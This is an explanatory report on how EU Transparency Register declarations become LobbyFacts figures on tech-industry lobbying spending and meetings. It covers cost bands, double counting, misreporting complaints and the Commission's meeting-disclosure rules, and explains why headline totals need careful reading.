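# Limits of the EU Transparency Register data behind LobbyFacts figures on tech lobbying

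## How a company's declaration becomes a LobbyFacts figure

LobbyFacts is an online database of lobbying at the institutions of the European Union, run by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany. It republishes what companies, trade associations, consultancies and other organisations declare about themselves in the EU Transparency Register, the official public database of EU lobbyists. It also lists lobbyists' meetings with senior officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Most headline figures on technology companies' lobbying in Brussels come from LobbyFacts.

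In October 2025 the two groups put the tech industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, reported the figure for Euronews, with Meta the top spender at €10 million. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives the earlier totals in the series, €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. Behind the newest total stand 733 registered organisations, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). Nobody took these sums from company accounts. They come out of a chain of steps:

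1. Once a year a company estimates what it spent on lobbying the EU institutions and picks the matching range, or band, in an online form.
2. The Secretariat, a joint staff of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, runs the register and checks some of the entries.
3. The register publishes its contents as a data file every day, and LobbyFacts copies the file.
4. The campaigners pick out the organisations that they count as digital industry, take the lowest value of nearly every band (the band floor) and add up. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) describes this method for the €113 million edition.
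5. Newspapers report the sum as what the industry spends.

Meta's €10 million figure is a minimum with no upper limit, because the top band in the form is "€10 million or more". The form also asks about the last closed financial year. For a company whose accounts follow the calendar year, a figure from October 2025 therefore covers 2024 at the latest, or 2023 if the company had not yet made its 2025 update. LobbyFacts figures are lobbyists' own estimates of their spending, and their reliability depends on the rules behind the form.

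### A "mandatory" register that is voluntary in law

The Commission opened the first register in 2008, after three years of argument over whether lobbyists should have to disclose anything. Joining was voluntary. Fewer than 1,500 organisations signed up at first, and many of the largest consultancies and law firms stayed away (Dinan 2021, *Lobbying Transparency*). In 2011 the Parliament and the Commission set up a joint register through an interinstitutional agreement, a contract-like arrangement on how EU institutions work together. They revised it in 2014, when the Council, which represents the member states' governments, became an observer. The Commission of that period also pledged to meet only registered lobbyists, and registrations jumped. The Council became a full signatory with the agreement of 20 May 2021, which took effect that July. By the end of 2022 more than 12,000 organisations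 and people were registered, according to a 2024 special report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor.

"Registration is voluntary" but becomes mandatory for key lobbying activities, according to a slide in *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by three members of the Secretariat that runs the register. *Lobbying in the EU* (Ridao and Araguàs, 2025) is less careful, stating that "registration is now mandatory". That wording matches the title of the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union), which includes the phrase "a mandatory transparency register".

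Under the agreement behind the Transparency Register, each institution decides which contacts and activities it will open only to registered lobbyists, a principle the agreement calls conditionality. The treaty article on which the agreement is based lets the three institutions arrange their cooperation and bind themselves, but not anyone else, so Article 15 of the agreement makes it binding "for the signatory institutions". A company therefore breaks no law by lobbying without registering, although a Commissioner who meets it breaks the Commission's rule.

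The European Court of Auditors explains that the agreement also cannot impose fines or criminal sanctions on lobbyists, because it is not legislation. Removal from the register is the main measure available. In serious cases the Secretariat can also ban a lobbyist from registering again for between 20 working days and two years, and publish the ban. From 2019 to 2022 the Secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year, almost all of them after a quality check or a missed update. The auditors counted six removals that followed a complaint and an investigation, and one ban.

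The complaints procedure is also lenient about wrong figures. Anyone can lodge a complaint, with evidence, within a year of the alleged breach. But if the complaint mainly concerns inaccurate or incomplete information, and the registrant corrects it within 20 working days of being told of the complaint, the Secretariat must close the case under the 2021 agreement and leave the registrant on the register. A company that had declared half its real spending would therefore keep its registration and pay no fine if it corrected the entry in time.

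German law is stricter than the EU register's rules. Lobbyists of the federal parliament and government have had to register since 1 January 2022. Those who register late, incorrectly, incompletely or not at all risk a fine of up to €20,000 for negligence and up to €50,000 for intent. For a company that spends €10 million a year on lobbying, €50,000 is half a percent of the budget, so the finding that it broke the law may deter it more than the fine. The EU register has no equivalent fine or finding.

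### The review of 2025

The three institutions had committed to reviewing the agreement by 2 July 2025, and the auditors timed their recommendations for that date. The Secretariat mapped how the agreement had worked, and the register's Management Board, made up of the three institutions' secretaries-general, endorsed the result on 21 May 2025. A month later, the member states' delegations in the Council agreed that the register worked well and that there was "no need to revise the IIA" (the interinstitutional agreement). The Council of the EU's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025), a note dated 20 June, invited the member states' ambassadors to confirm this and left further improvements to "the existing framework". The mapping and the board's minutes appeared on 3 July, a day after the deadline, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Documents*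 page.

In November 2025 the Secretariat still presented the 2021 agreement as the text in force. Campaigners were still asking for a replacement in 2026, when LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* called a legally binding register "long overdue".

Binding EU rules on lobbying may come sooner for a much narrower group, those who lobby on behalf of non-EU countries. On 2 December 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position on a draft directive covering this work, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) reports that these organisations and individuals would have to register, and that the member state whose officials they target would monitor and enforce the rules. Negotiations with the Parliament come next. The directive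 would not cover a technology company lobbying on its own account, so it would not change figures like the €151 million.

### What a registrant has to declare

An organisation applying to register gives its name, legal form, goals and memberships, the people responsible for its EU relations, and the EU laws and policies it tries to influence. It estimates how many people lobby for it, counting each at 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a full-time job. It also lists any EU grants that help pay its running costs. It must then update the entry every year. The register sends automatic reminders, and a registrant that ignores them faces suspension and then removal.

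What the registrant declares about money depends on whose interests it says it represents. Under the 2014 rules everybody had to estimate yearly lobbying costs. The form that came in with the 2021 agreement, in September of that year, split registrants into three groups:

| Interests the registrant says it represents | Typical registrants | What it declares |
|---|---|---|
| Its own or its members' | Companies, trade associations | Yearly EU lobbying costs, in a band; the name of each intermediary it hires and the cost of each, also in a band |
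| Its clients' | Consultancies, law firms | Revenue from each client, in a band, and the EU proposals it worked on for that client |
| No commercial interests | NGOs, foundations, universities | Total budget; main types of funding; the name and amount of each contributor above both 10% of the budget and €10,000 |

Only the first row produces a lobbying cost, so the tech totals depend on what companies and their associations estimate their own costs to be. The second row records some of the same money as received by intermediaries (consultancies, law firms and other registrants that lobby for clients), since a company should include what it pays them in its own costs.

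The third row has no lobbying cost. An NGO with a budget of €3 million may spend most of it on lobbying in Brussels or almost none, and readers can't tell which from its entry. The tech industry's €151 million covers only lobbying, while the combined budgets of digital rights groups cover everything they do, so the two figures are not directly comparable. These non-commercial registrants have dropped out of the LobbyFacts spending rankings since September 2021, although their older declarations remain. The campaigners want every registrant to state a yearly lobbying figure again.

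Registrants may choose any of the three rows, whatever their legal form, though the Secretariat offers guidance with examples. The European Court of Auditors found that, in October 2022 data, 1,207 of the 3,529 registrants calling themselves "NGOs, platforms, networks and similar", about a third, said they represented their own or their members' interests. They therefore did not have to name their funders. The auditors saw a risk that organisations could use this choice to avoid disclosure. They did not show that any of the 1,207 had chosen wrongly, and a network that speaks for its members can reasonably choose that row. But they found no evidence that the Secretariat had systematically checked the choice for NGOs registered before the 2021 agreement. A check is now compulsory for new declarations.

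A think tank that depends on money from technology companies could also make the opposite choice and declare that it represents no commercial interests. The register would then show its large funders, but the think tank would add nothing to a total of lobbying costs.

### What LobbyFacts does with the entries

LobbyFacts updates its copy of the register daily. Its main addition is an archive of the daily files since February 2012, which lets readers follow one company's declarations over many years. On the register's own website, an organisation's earlier declarations can disappear when it leaves and returns. The auditors found that one lobbyist was removed in May 2020 for missing an update and readmitted in June under a new identification number, after which the public could no longer see anything filed under the old number. The LobbyFacts archive has gaps, including some in 2013. The largest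 is from 19 September 2021 to 13 May 2022, a period for which LobbyFacts shows nothing because the daily files lacked financial data for some registrants during the switch to the new form.

LobbyFacts differs from the register in a few places. Its *Disclaimer* explains that the register shows consultancies' total revenue only in very wide bands, so LobbyFacts instead adds up the lower bounds of the bands for their individual clients. It calls the resulting total a likely "major under-estimate". The team is also still working to link several hundred duplicate entries from organisations that registered more than once.

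The second source is the Commission's list of lobby meetings, published since December 2014. LobbyFacts matches each meeting to the lobbyist's entry in the register and updates this data weekly. Until the end of 2024, the list covered only meetings with Commissioners, members of their private offices (cabinets) and Directors-General, who head the Commission's departments. Since 1 January 2025, it has also covered meetings with officials who have management functions, according to LobbyFacts' page about the project.

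On the same page, the campaigners behind LobbyFacts call for a legally binding register with effective sanctions for inaccurate data, fuller disclosure, and publication of all lobby meetings, including those of lower-ranking officials. They therefore have a stake in the debate in which their figures are used. This hardly matters for a single entry, because anyone can compare it with the official register. It matters more for a total, because the campaigners decide which organisations belong to the tech industry. However, they use the lower bound of each cost band, which reduces the total even though a larger one would help their case.

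The original data is the weaker point. LobbyFacts tells users to check everything against the official sources. It warns that registrants alone are responsible for what they file and that some entries are "inaccurate, incomplete or otherwise misleading". LobbyControl calls the register "riddled with inaccurate data" and says the register has too few staff to verify the data.

In 2024 the Secretariat checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing registrations, according to Navarro and colleagues. For a new applicant, it first checks whether the organisation is real, eligible and active in EU lobbying, and it looks at the rest of the form if something in that check seems unsatisfactory. The auditors could compare declared EU grants with the Commission's payment records, but a company's lobbying costs are recorded in its own books, and the Secretariat sees no proof of them unless it asks.

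## Checking a spending total

A newspaper reader can't ask a company to prove its lobbying costs, but can check which organisations a total covers, how wide a range the declared cost bands allow, whether the same money is counted twice, and whether the declarations are believable. Some headline figures look quite different after these checks.

### Whom the total covers

The largest published total for tech lobbying in Brussels is more than four times the smallest. The two smaller totals below come from *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a translated news article on the €151 million study, and *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies.

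| Total | Whom it covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| €151 million | 733 digital companies and associations | October 2025 | TechCentral.ie |
| €73 million | The 23 tech companies and associations that declare €1 million or more each | May 2026 | LobbyControl |
| About €50 million (a third of €151 million) | The ten largest spenders | October 2025 | *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* |
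| More than €35 million | Five firms | 2025 | SOMO |

All four figures can be right because the smaller groups are subsets of the larger ones, although the €73 million comes from entries about half a year newer than those behind the €151 million. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) gives a total of €67 million for tech registrants that each declared at least €1 million, as of February 2025. If these big spenders declared around €70 million that October, the other 710 or so organisations declared about €80 million, or some €115,000 each on average. Marinescu (2025), in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, therefore attributes to Big Tech spending that was mostly declared by smaller companies and associations.

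The total also depends on how the campaigners defined the tech industry. *The Lobby Network* (2021), the €97 million study, started from 1,277 registrants with an interest in the digital economy. It kept companies that sell hardware, software, telecommunications or information services, and dropped broadcasters, publishers, banks and most consultancies. It then added members of the big digital trade associations, registered or not. This gave 612 organisations, but 84 had no register entry and 18 had declared no spending. The study also left out the spending of 69 companies based mainly in other industries, such as Bayer and Bosch. So at most 510 of the 612 organisations contributed to the €97 million, and dividing the total by 612 gives too low an average.

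Journalists sometimes mistake the campaigners' choices for the register's rules. In February 2025 the two groups published a league table of 162 companies and associations from all industries that each declared at least €1 million, for a total of €343 million. Soler (2025) wrote in the Euronews article *Big tech, banking, energy* that only entities spending over €1 million had to disclose their budgets. The campaigners chose that threshold themselves, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) explains. The register has no such threshold, and even a company that spends €20,000 has to declare a spending band.

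AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* gives the 2023 total as €131 million instead of €113 million. The error is easy to catch because the article also gives the correct growth rate of 33.6%, and a rise from €131 million to €151 million would be only 15%.

### What the bands leave open

Because the campaigners add up band floors, their totals are close to the minimum that registrants declared. The shortfall is proportionally largest for small spenders. A company in the €100,000 to €199,999 band is counted as €100,000 but may have spent almost twice that, while one in the €500,000 to €599,999 band can have spent at most a fifth more than the floor. Leaving Meta aside, the €151 million total is therefore probably further below the true sum of the declarations than the €73 million total, because it includes hundreds of small registrants.

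The exception is the lowest band, €0 to €9,999, which would otherwise count as zero. The 2021 and 2023 studies used its midpoint, and *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* reports the same €5,000 for 2025. Techzine's *Big Tech boosts lobbies to European Union significantly* says a quarter of the 651 organisations in the 2023 study spent less than €5,000, which looks like a misreading of the value assigned to this band. If about 160 organisations were counted at €5,000 each, they contributed only €0.8 million of the €113 million total.

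Growth rates need more care, because the starting and ending figures are both bands. LobbyControl puts Amazon at €9 million in May 2026, up €7.25 million since 2020. Pisonero Hernández (2026), in *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, reports this as a rise of 414%. But the 2020 band covers €1.75 million to just under €2 million, and the 2026 band covers €9 million to just under €10 million. The rise could therefore be anywhere from about 350% (€2 million to €9 million) to about 471% (€1.75 million to €10 million). The data show only that Amazon's declared spending grew to about five times its 2020 level.

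Meta is in the top band, which has no upper limit, so the largest possible rise in its spending can't be calculated. The lower limit of its band went from €4.25 million in 2020 to €10 million, an increase that LobbyControl gives as 135.29%. The two decimal places are meaningless, since Meta could now double its lobbying budget without changing its band or the sector total. Registrants can state an exact sum elsewhere in the entry, as the European Chemical Industry Council does with €12.29 million. It is impossible to tell from Meta's band whether it spends more or less than that group.

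The size of a decrease is just as uncertain. LobbyControl writes that the food company Danone cut its declared budget to one eighth in February 2026, from the €400,000–€499,999 band to the €50,000–€99,999 band. With bands this wide, the new budget could be anything from a tenth to a quarter of the old one.

The shortfall can also be large for consultancies. If forty clients each pay a consultancy between €50,000 and €99,999, LobbyFacts would show a total of €2 million, though the consultancy might have earned almost €4 million from them.

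### Double counting and missing money

Amazon and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE may both declare the same money when Amazon pays it as a membership fee and DIGITALEUROPE spends it on lobbying. Both were among the ten largest spenders in the €151 million study, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Guidance for an earlier version of the register, reproduced by EUbusiness, suggested that companies start with the full budget of their Brussels office, including association membership fees, and subtract whatever was not lobbying.

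The 2021 agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, limits the overlap a little by counting work that a company does exclusively on behalf of an association as the association's activity. But a company declares its lobbying costs as one sum, so a reader can't subtract the fees it pays to associations. The amount counted twice can't exceed the associations' own declared spending.

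Payments to consultancies can also be counted twice, so LobbyControl left lobby firms and law firms out of the 2026 league table. Google's own lobbying budget probably already includes what it pays a consultancy, so adding the consultancy's income from Google would double-count that money.

Other money may not appear at all. *The Lobby Network* describes two groups that claim to speak for small companies: Allied for Startups, which receives funding from Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple, and SME Connect, which has Google, Facebook and Amazon among its members. The large companies became more open about these ties only under public pressure. Under the 2021 agreement, commissioning research counts as lobbying if it aims to influence EU policy, so a company should include the cost of a study meant to influence a draft law. General support for a think tank is harder to classify. If the company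 leaves it out and the think tank registers as non-commercial, the money does not appear in any lobbying total.

SOMO argues that large tech companies fund research on pending laws because the results will mostly support their positions, even where the researchers believe in their work. That may well be true, but we can't tell from it how much money is missing. The rules on declaring such ties were also unclear. In 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, suggested that the Secretariat clarify what it means by "affiliates", and the Secretariat revised its guidance on affiliation, according to the EU Transparency Register.

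The total often leaves out lobbying of national governments on EU laws, too. Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft spent €8.8 million on lobbying in Berlin in 2024, according to Xpert.Digital. Some of that presumably concerned EU rules, but how much is unclear.

### Whether the declarations are believable

A quick test of a spending total is to divide it by the registrant's number of lobbyists, counted as full-time posts. The tech industry's €151 million works out at about €170,000 for each of its 890 posts. The Italian arms manufacturer Leonardo declared seven posts and a Brussels office on €300,000 to €399,999, which is at most about €57,000 per post. The European Biogas Association declared total costs of under €100,000 but payments of €156,000 to three intermediaries, which is inconsistent unless the two sums cover different years. LobbyControl gives both registrants as examples of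 possible under-reporting.

In December 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory, SOMO and LobbyControl complained that Amazon had under-declared its lobbying spending for years. Amazon had declared €2.75 million. It raised this to at least €4.5 million in spring 2024 and later to €5 million (Kroet, 2024, *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M*). The Secretariat also asked Amazon to declare its relationships with two think tanks, and two consultancies added the company to their client lists. Amazon replied that it updates its entry "in line with the guidelines".

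The correction came to €2.25 million, almost a third of the €7.25 million rise in Amazon's declared spending since 2020. If the 2020 figure was also too low, Amazon's real spending grew more slowly than its declared spending.

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, tested the register more systematically. It analysed all 12,653 entries as of 5 October 2022 and looked more closely at 100 chosen based on risk. The audit's English web page omits the detailed list of errors, but the Swedish PDF, *EU:s öppenhetsregister innehåller relevant men begränsad information om lobbyverksamhet* (2024), includes it.

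Blank fields were rare. Lobbying costs were missing from 27 entries, and 25 did not state whose interests the registrant represented. The auditors could compare the EU grants in 135 entries with the Commission's accounts, and the amounts matched in only six. Lobbying costs are not necessarily as unreliable, since registrants may have misunderstood which grants to list, but the mismatches are a reason for caution about the sums that registrants enter.

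The Secretariat checked about 34% of registrants a year from 2019 to 2022, and had the equivalent of ten full-time staff in 2022. Its software flags inconsistent entries and ranks them by risk, but staff did not use this systematically to decide whom to check. The European Commission (2024) replied that the auditors' data ended in October 2022 and that the move to the new rules had naturally affected data quality, which is a good reason not to treat the error rates as current. The Ombudsman's 2024 suggestions, as summarised in the Commission's reply to her, nevertheless included checking doubtful information against independent or public sources.

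Campaigners do some of this checking. In 2022 they sent the Secretariat a list of about 430 suspect entries, which it promised to examine "as a matter of priority", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022). In February 2025 they challenged 28 more. Seventeen registrants then updated their figures, seven left the register and four confirmed their information was correct, according to the Secretariat's letter, reported in The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*.

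The campaigners put the resulting changes at €47.745 million:

- €2.45 million in additions, including €850,000 from Nestlé and €600,000 from Yara, a chemical company
- €23.145 million in reductions
- €22.15 million in entries that disappeared from the register, among them Charleroi Entreprendre, a Belgian business-support body that had declared up to €2 million without a single registered lobby meeting

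About 95% of the money was therefore over-reporting. This is consistent with the campaigners' view that their totals are underestimates, because they had already removed 12 suspected over-reporters from the league table before calculating the €343 million total. In 2026 they removed 16 of 189 entries in the same way. Only the additions are relevant to the €343 million total, and they come to €2.45 million, less than 1% of it.

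We can't tell from the complaint how common either error is, because the campaigners picked entries that looked odd. An unknown firm that declares €2 million stands out more than a famous company that declares €6 million but spends €8 million. The stronger reasons to expect an underestimate are that the total uses the bottom of each spending band and leaves out companies that wrongly declare less than €1 million.

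The tech totals are more exposed to over-reporting. The published method notes for the 2021 and 2023 studies include no step for removing implausibly high entries, and one of the 12 organisations suspected of over-reporting in 2025, the FIWARE Foundation, promotes open-source software. Sorting the entries by size and looking for unfamiliar names near the top is a useful check before using a tech total.

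### Comparing one year with another

Registrants update their entries at different times of the year, so a total for a given day mixes financial years. This can make a large difference to a company's figures, as it does for Apple. In the 2026 league table, Apple's spending is €8 million, up €6 million since 2020, which implies €2 million in 2020. But Corporate Europe Observatory had Apple at €3.5 million in 2020.

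Both figures are probably right. LobbyControl used the register as it stood on 11 May 2020, when Apple's latest declaration would have covered an earlier year, while the €3.5 million seems to be what Apple later declared for 2020. A rise from €3.5 million to €8 million is 129%, not the 300% that Pisonero Hernández reported. The same article is also wrong to say that the tech companies spent €73 million "in 2026", because their declarations of May 2026 covered years that had already closed.

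The group of organisations also changes. Subtracting the 2025 league table's total from the 2026 total (€381.75 million, 173 registrants) gives growth of €38.75 million. LobbyControl's figure is €27.55 million, because it compares the same 173 registrants a year apart. This method is better, but it still tends to overstate growth. The campaigners choose the group by its current spending, so a company that cut its budget from €1.5 million to €800,000 is left out and its cut isn't counted.

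The group of organisations behind the €97 million, €113 million and €151 million totals changes from one total to the next. Xpert.Digital reports that the number of registered digital organisations rose 30%, from 565 in 2023 to 733 in 2025, while spending rose 34%. The 2023 study counted 651 organisations, but that may include companies without a register entry, as the 2021 count did. With either 2023 figure, part of the spending increase could come from newly counted organisations rather than bigger budgets.

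The increase from €97 million to €113 million also spans the change of form in September 2021. The campaigners collected the data for the €97 million total between April and June of that year, so only the €113 million and €151 million totals are based on declarations made on the same form. This matters little for companies, but an association that switched to non-commercial status would have dropped out of the later totals even if it spent just as much.

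When checking a single registrant, it helps to look at its LobbyFacts entries from before and after the archive's 2021–22 gap and to search for a second registration number. Otherwise, a company that left the register and came back may look like a newcomer.

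## Finding the lobbyists and meetings that the records miss

A spending total includes only registered organisations, but an organisation can do a lot of lobbying in Brussels without registering. It can talk to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) one on one, email officials, publish research and lobby national governments.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a set of slides for journalists, describes how MCC Brussels, a think tank that the campaigners call far-right, operated without registering, did not disclose its funders, and co-hosted events in the Parliament. The campaigners complained to the register's Secretariat, which opened an investigation. Under the 2021 agreement, the Secretariat handles complaints only about registrants, so MCC Brussels had presumably registered by then.

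Other organisations register late, when they need a meeting or an access pass that requires it. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), an article for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, reports that 4,112 organisations joined the register in 2025, compared with hundreds a year for most of the past decade. Kergueno attributes the increase largely to stricter rules at the Commission and the Parliament. The jump was probably less sudden, since the Secretariat had already checked 3,536 new applications in 2024. The stricter rules also help explain why more digital organisations are registered than in 2023, as Marinescu reports. Some of the growth in the tech totals may therefore be older lobbying that has only now become visible.

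### New, suspended and removed registrants

A new registrant can show zero spending while it is lobbying heavily. Under the annex to the 2021 agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the cost estimate must "cover a full year of operations" and refer to the last financial year closed when the organisation registered or made its annual update.

A company that starts up in March 2025, keeps calendar-year accounts and registers that September has no closed financial year to report. When its first update is due in September 2026, its 2025 accounts cover only ten months, so a full-year figure may not appear until 2027. An older company that opens a Brussels office in January 2025 and registers immediately can report on 2024, but it may truthfully declare almost nothing for that year.

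Lists of current consultancies and clients partly solve this problem. Clients must name any consultancy they currently use, even if they hired it after the last closed year, and consultancies must likewise name their current clients. A new company with no declared spending but two lobbying consultancies is clearly active.

Suspension and removal can also hide a lobbyist. The Secretariat may suspend an entry as a precaution when it opens an investigation, so suspension does not prove wrongdoing. In December 2022 it suspended a lobbyist implicated in "Qatargate", the scandal over allegations that Qatar had unlawfully influenced MEPs. The European Court of Auditors found that the lobbyist's activities, budget and meetings then disappeared from the public website until March 2023, when the register began to show information on suspended registrants.

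Totals calculated from the register's current entries leave out removed organisations, even those that continue to lobby. Their older entries should still be in the LobbyFacts archive. The auditors asked the institutions to publish the full history of suspended and removed lobbyists, including their meetings, by the end of 2025.

### Who must meet only registered lobbyists, and who must publish

The three institutions apply conditionality very differently, and their duties to publish meetings do not always match it.

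| Institution | Who may meet only registered lobbyists | Who must publish meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The Secretary-General and Directors-General of its secretariat | Nobody |
| Member states' representations in Brussels | Ambassadors and their deputies, during their country's Council presidency and the six months before it (a political commitment) | The same people, for the same period |
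| Parliament | Nobody, for individual meetings | All MEPs and their assistants |
| Commission | Commissioners, their cabinets and all managers down to heads of unit | The same people, with minutes |

The Council signed the agreement on the register in 2021, but this changed little for most lobbyists. The requirement to register before a meeting covers only the top civil servants of the Council's General Secretariat, which supports the ministers' work. Other staff are only encouraged to check the register before a meeting. Lobbyists must also register before attending the secretariat's thematic briefings or speaking at its public events.

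National ministers and diplomats take the Council's decisions, however, and the 2021 agreement lets each member state set its own conditions for lobbyists who contact its permanent representation, the country's embassy to the EU. The member states made only a joint political declaration about their ambassadors and deputy ambassadors. The declaration is tied to the Council presidency, which rotates every six months among 27 countries. It applies to two countries at a time, and so to four diplomats, and covers each country for one year in every thirteen and a half.

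Lobbying in national capitals falls outside even this commitment. The Irish Times (2026) reported in January that Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin, was pressing the Irish government to argue for weaker EU rules on technology and data protection. Ireland was due to take over the presidency that July, so its ambassador in Brussels was already covered, but ministers in Dublin were not. Researchers can look for such contacts in national registers. The auditors counted eight member states with mandatory registers, including Ireland, Germany and France.

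MEPs may meet unregistered lobbyists, although the European Parliament recommends against it. Lobbyists must register to get a long-term access pass or speak at a committee hearing. Since July 2023, they must also register to co-host or actively take part in an event on the Parliament's premises. Before that change, an unregistered NGO later linked to Qatargate co-hosted a conference there with the Parliament's own services.

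At first, only committee chairs, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists before the relevant votes. Rapporteurs are the MEPs who steer a draft law through the Parliament, and shadow rapporteurs follow the same law for other political groups. Since 1 November 2023, all MEPs and their assistants have had to publish such meetings.

*By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) points out that MEPs must publish a meeting whether or not the lobbyist is registered. The Parliament's records of these meetings, which LobbyFacts does not include, are therefore a good place to look for organisations missing from the register, or for signs that a company was lobbying before it registered.

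Until the end of 2024, the Commission had to disclose only the meetings of its top officials, about 400 people. The duty now covers more officials, but in May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory's slides still described it as covering only meetings with Commissioners, cabinets and Directors-General.

Two European Commission decisions of 4 December 2024 changed the rules from 1 January 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) covers Commissioners and their cabinets, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) covers managers, including deputy Directors-General, directors and heads of unit. According to *Success for Lobby Transparency* (Freund, 2024), a statement by a Green MEP, the rules now cover over 1,500 officials, some 1,100 more than before. These officials may not meet unregistered lobbyists who fall under the 2021 agreement. Within two weeks of a meeting, they must publish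 its date, place, subject and participants, along with minutes of the main points and any conclusions.

The auditors had recommended that directors and more senior officials meet only registered lobbyists, and the Commission went further. LobbyFacts includes this wider set of meetings but still calls them all "high-level", so a company's count can jump between 2024 and 2025 even if its lobbying did not change.

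### Whether officials follow the new rules

EUmatrix's *EU Policy Engagement Index* (2025) found that 115 directors and 329 heads of unit had published meetings in the first months of the Commission that took office in December 2024. They make up about 40% of the 1,100 officials newly required to publish meetings. Some of the others may have broken the rule, but many may have had no meetings to publish, since not every unit deals with lobbyists.

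The records omit at least one meeting that seems to fall clearly under the rules. In March 2025, senior officials of the Commission's energy department held a "kickoff call" on the EU's methane rules with ExxonMobil, the US Chamber of Commerce and other representatives of the gas industry. The Commission never disclosed the call, according to *Commission failed to meet transparency rules in secret EU-US talks* (Batista Cabanas, 2026), a Euronews article based on internal documents obtained by a climate NGO. The Commission did not comment. One case can't show how common such omissions are, and outsiders usually learn of them only when someone requests the documents.

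The published minutes often contain little detail. The Good Lobby (2025), a group that campaigns for fairer access to policymakers, summarised an investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money. The investigation found published minutes that consisted of a phrase like "current affairs" or a 25-word paragraph. One of these meetings was between Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Commission Vice-President Teresa Ribera. More detailed confidential minutes existed, but the Commission released them only on request and heavily redacted.

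The minutes also don't name the people who spoke for a company. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it publishes the names of organisations and self-employed lobbyists, and that it treats what an organisation's representatives say as the organisation's view. Readers therefore can't use the minutes to find out whether a former official has returned as a lobbyist.

### Contacts that still escape

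Even full compliance would leave large gaps, because the new rules do not cover about 95% of the Commission's more than 30,000 staff. Many of these staff never deal with lobbyists, but some are policy officers who draft legislation. An Ombudsman inquiry from 2021 to 2023 found that tobacco industry representatives also met lower-level officials, and those meetings did not have to be reported at the time, according to Euronews (2025). The new rules would cover such a meeting with a head of unit, but not one with a member of the unit's staff.

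The definition of a meeting also excludes some lobbying. Both 2024 decisions define a meeting as "an encounter organised at the initiative of" either side to discuss EU policy or legislation. A conversation at a reception is exempt as a spontaneous or social meeting, even if the lobbyist uses it to argue about a draft law. The auditors had asked the institutions to publish unscheduled meetings where lobbying took place, but the Commission did not adopt this recommendation.

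A company can email detailed amendments without leaving a trace in the meeting data, because an email is not an encounter in any normal sense. It is less clear whether phone calls count. Under the previous rules, the Commission counted videoconferences and pre-arranged conference calls as meetings, but not one-to-one phone calls. The new decisions do not mention phone calls. They dropped the word "bilateral" from the old definition, which makes it harder to argue that a group discussion is not a meeting.

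A group discussion can still go unrecorded under another exemption, for submissions made in response to "direct and specific requests" from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. On 6 February 2025 the Commission held a closed roundtable on Omnibus I, a package that cut back companies' sustainability obligations. It relied on the exemption and published no agenda, participants or minutes. Transparency International EU got the Commission's list of participants 17 months later, after appealing an access-to-documents request. Kergueno and colleagues found that the list had 110 organisations, that at least two-thirds of them represented business, and that 12 were not in the Transparency Register.

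The roundtable replaced a public consultation. Kergueno and colleagues warn that the Commission's planned changes to its consultation rules could make such events standard practice, because the plans set no registration or transparency requirements for them. A technology company could then comment on a draft law at the Commission's invitation without adding to its meeting count.

The European Parliament's entry records offer a rough check on the meetings that MEPs declare. Lobbyists entered the building 62,684 times in a year, according to *62,684 entries a year* (Manickawasagar, 2026), an analysis for the campaign group Reclaim Finance. In another analysis, The Good Lobby could not link over 60% of visits by fossil fuel lobbyists to any declared meeting. MEPs did not necessarily hide meetings in those cases, since a lobbyist may have come to watch a committee debate or see a member of the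 Parliament's staff, neither of which an MEP would have to publish.

Access passes are also a poor guide to meetings because companies without them can still meet MEPs. The Parliament withdrew Amazon's passes in February 2024, after the company refused to attend a hearing on working conditions in its warehouses. Amazon still had 49 meetings with MEPs in the first half of 2025.

### What a meeting count measures

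The Amazon figure comes from the same study as the €151 million spending total. The study's headline count for Big Tech in the first half of 2025 was 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs, as Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* also reports. Marinescu gives the numbers for each company, and they do not add up to the totals:

| Company | Commission meetings | Meetings with MEPs |
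|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43 | 49 |
| Microsoft | 36 | 34 |
| Google | 35 | 47 |
| Apple | 29 | 47 |
| Meta | 27 | 63 |
| Sum of the five | 170 | 240 |
| Reported total | 146 | 232 |

The likely explanation is that several of the firms attended some meetings together, and the study counted each joint meeting once in the total but once per firm in the company figures. The surplus of 24 at the Commission could come from 24 meetings with two of the firms, or from as few as six with all five. Both sets of numbers can be right, but adding up the company figures would overstate the number of meetings by 16%.

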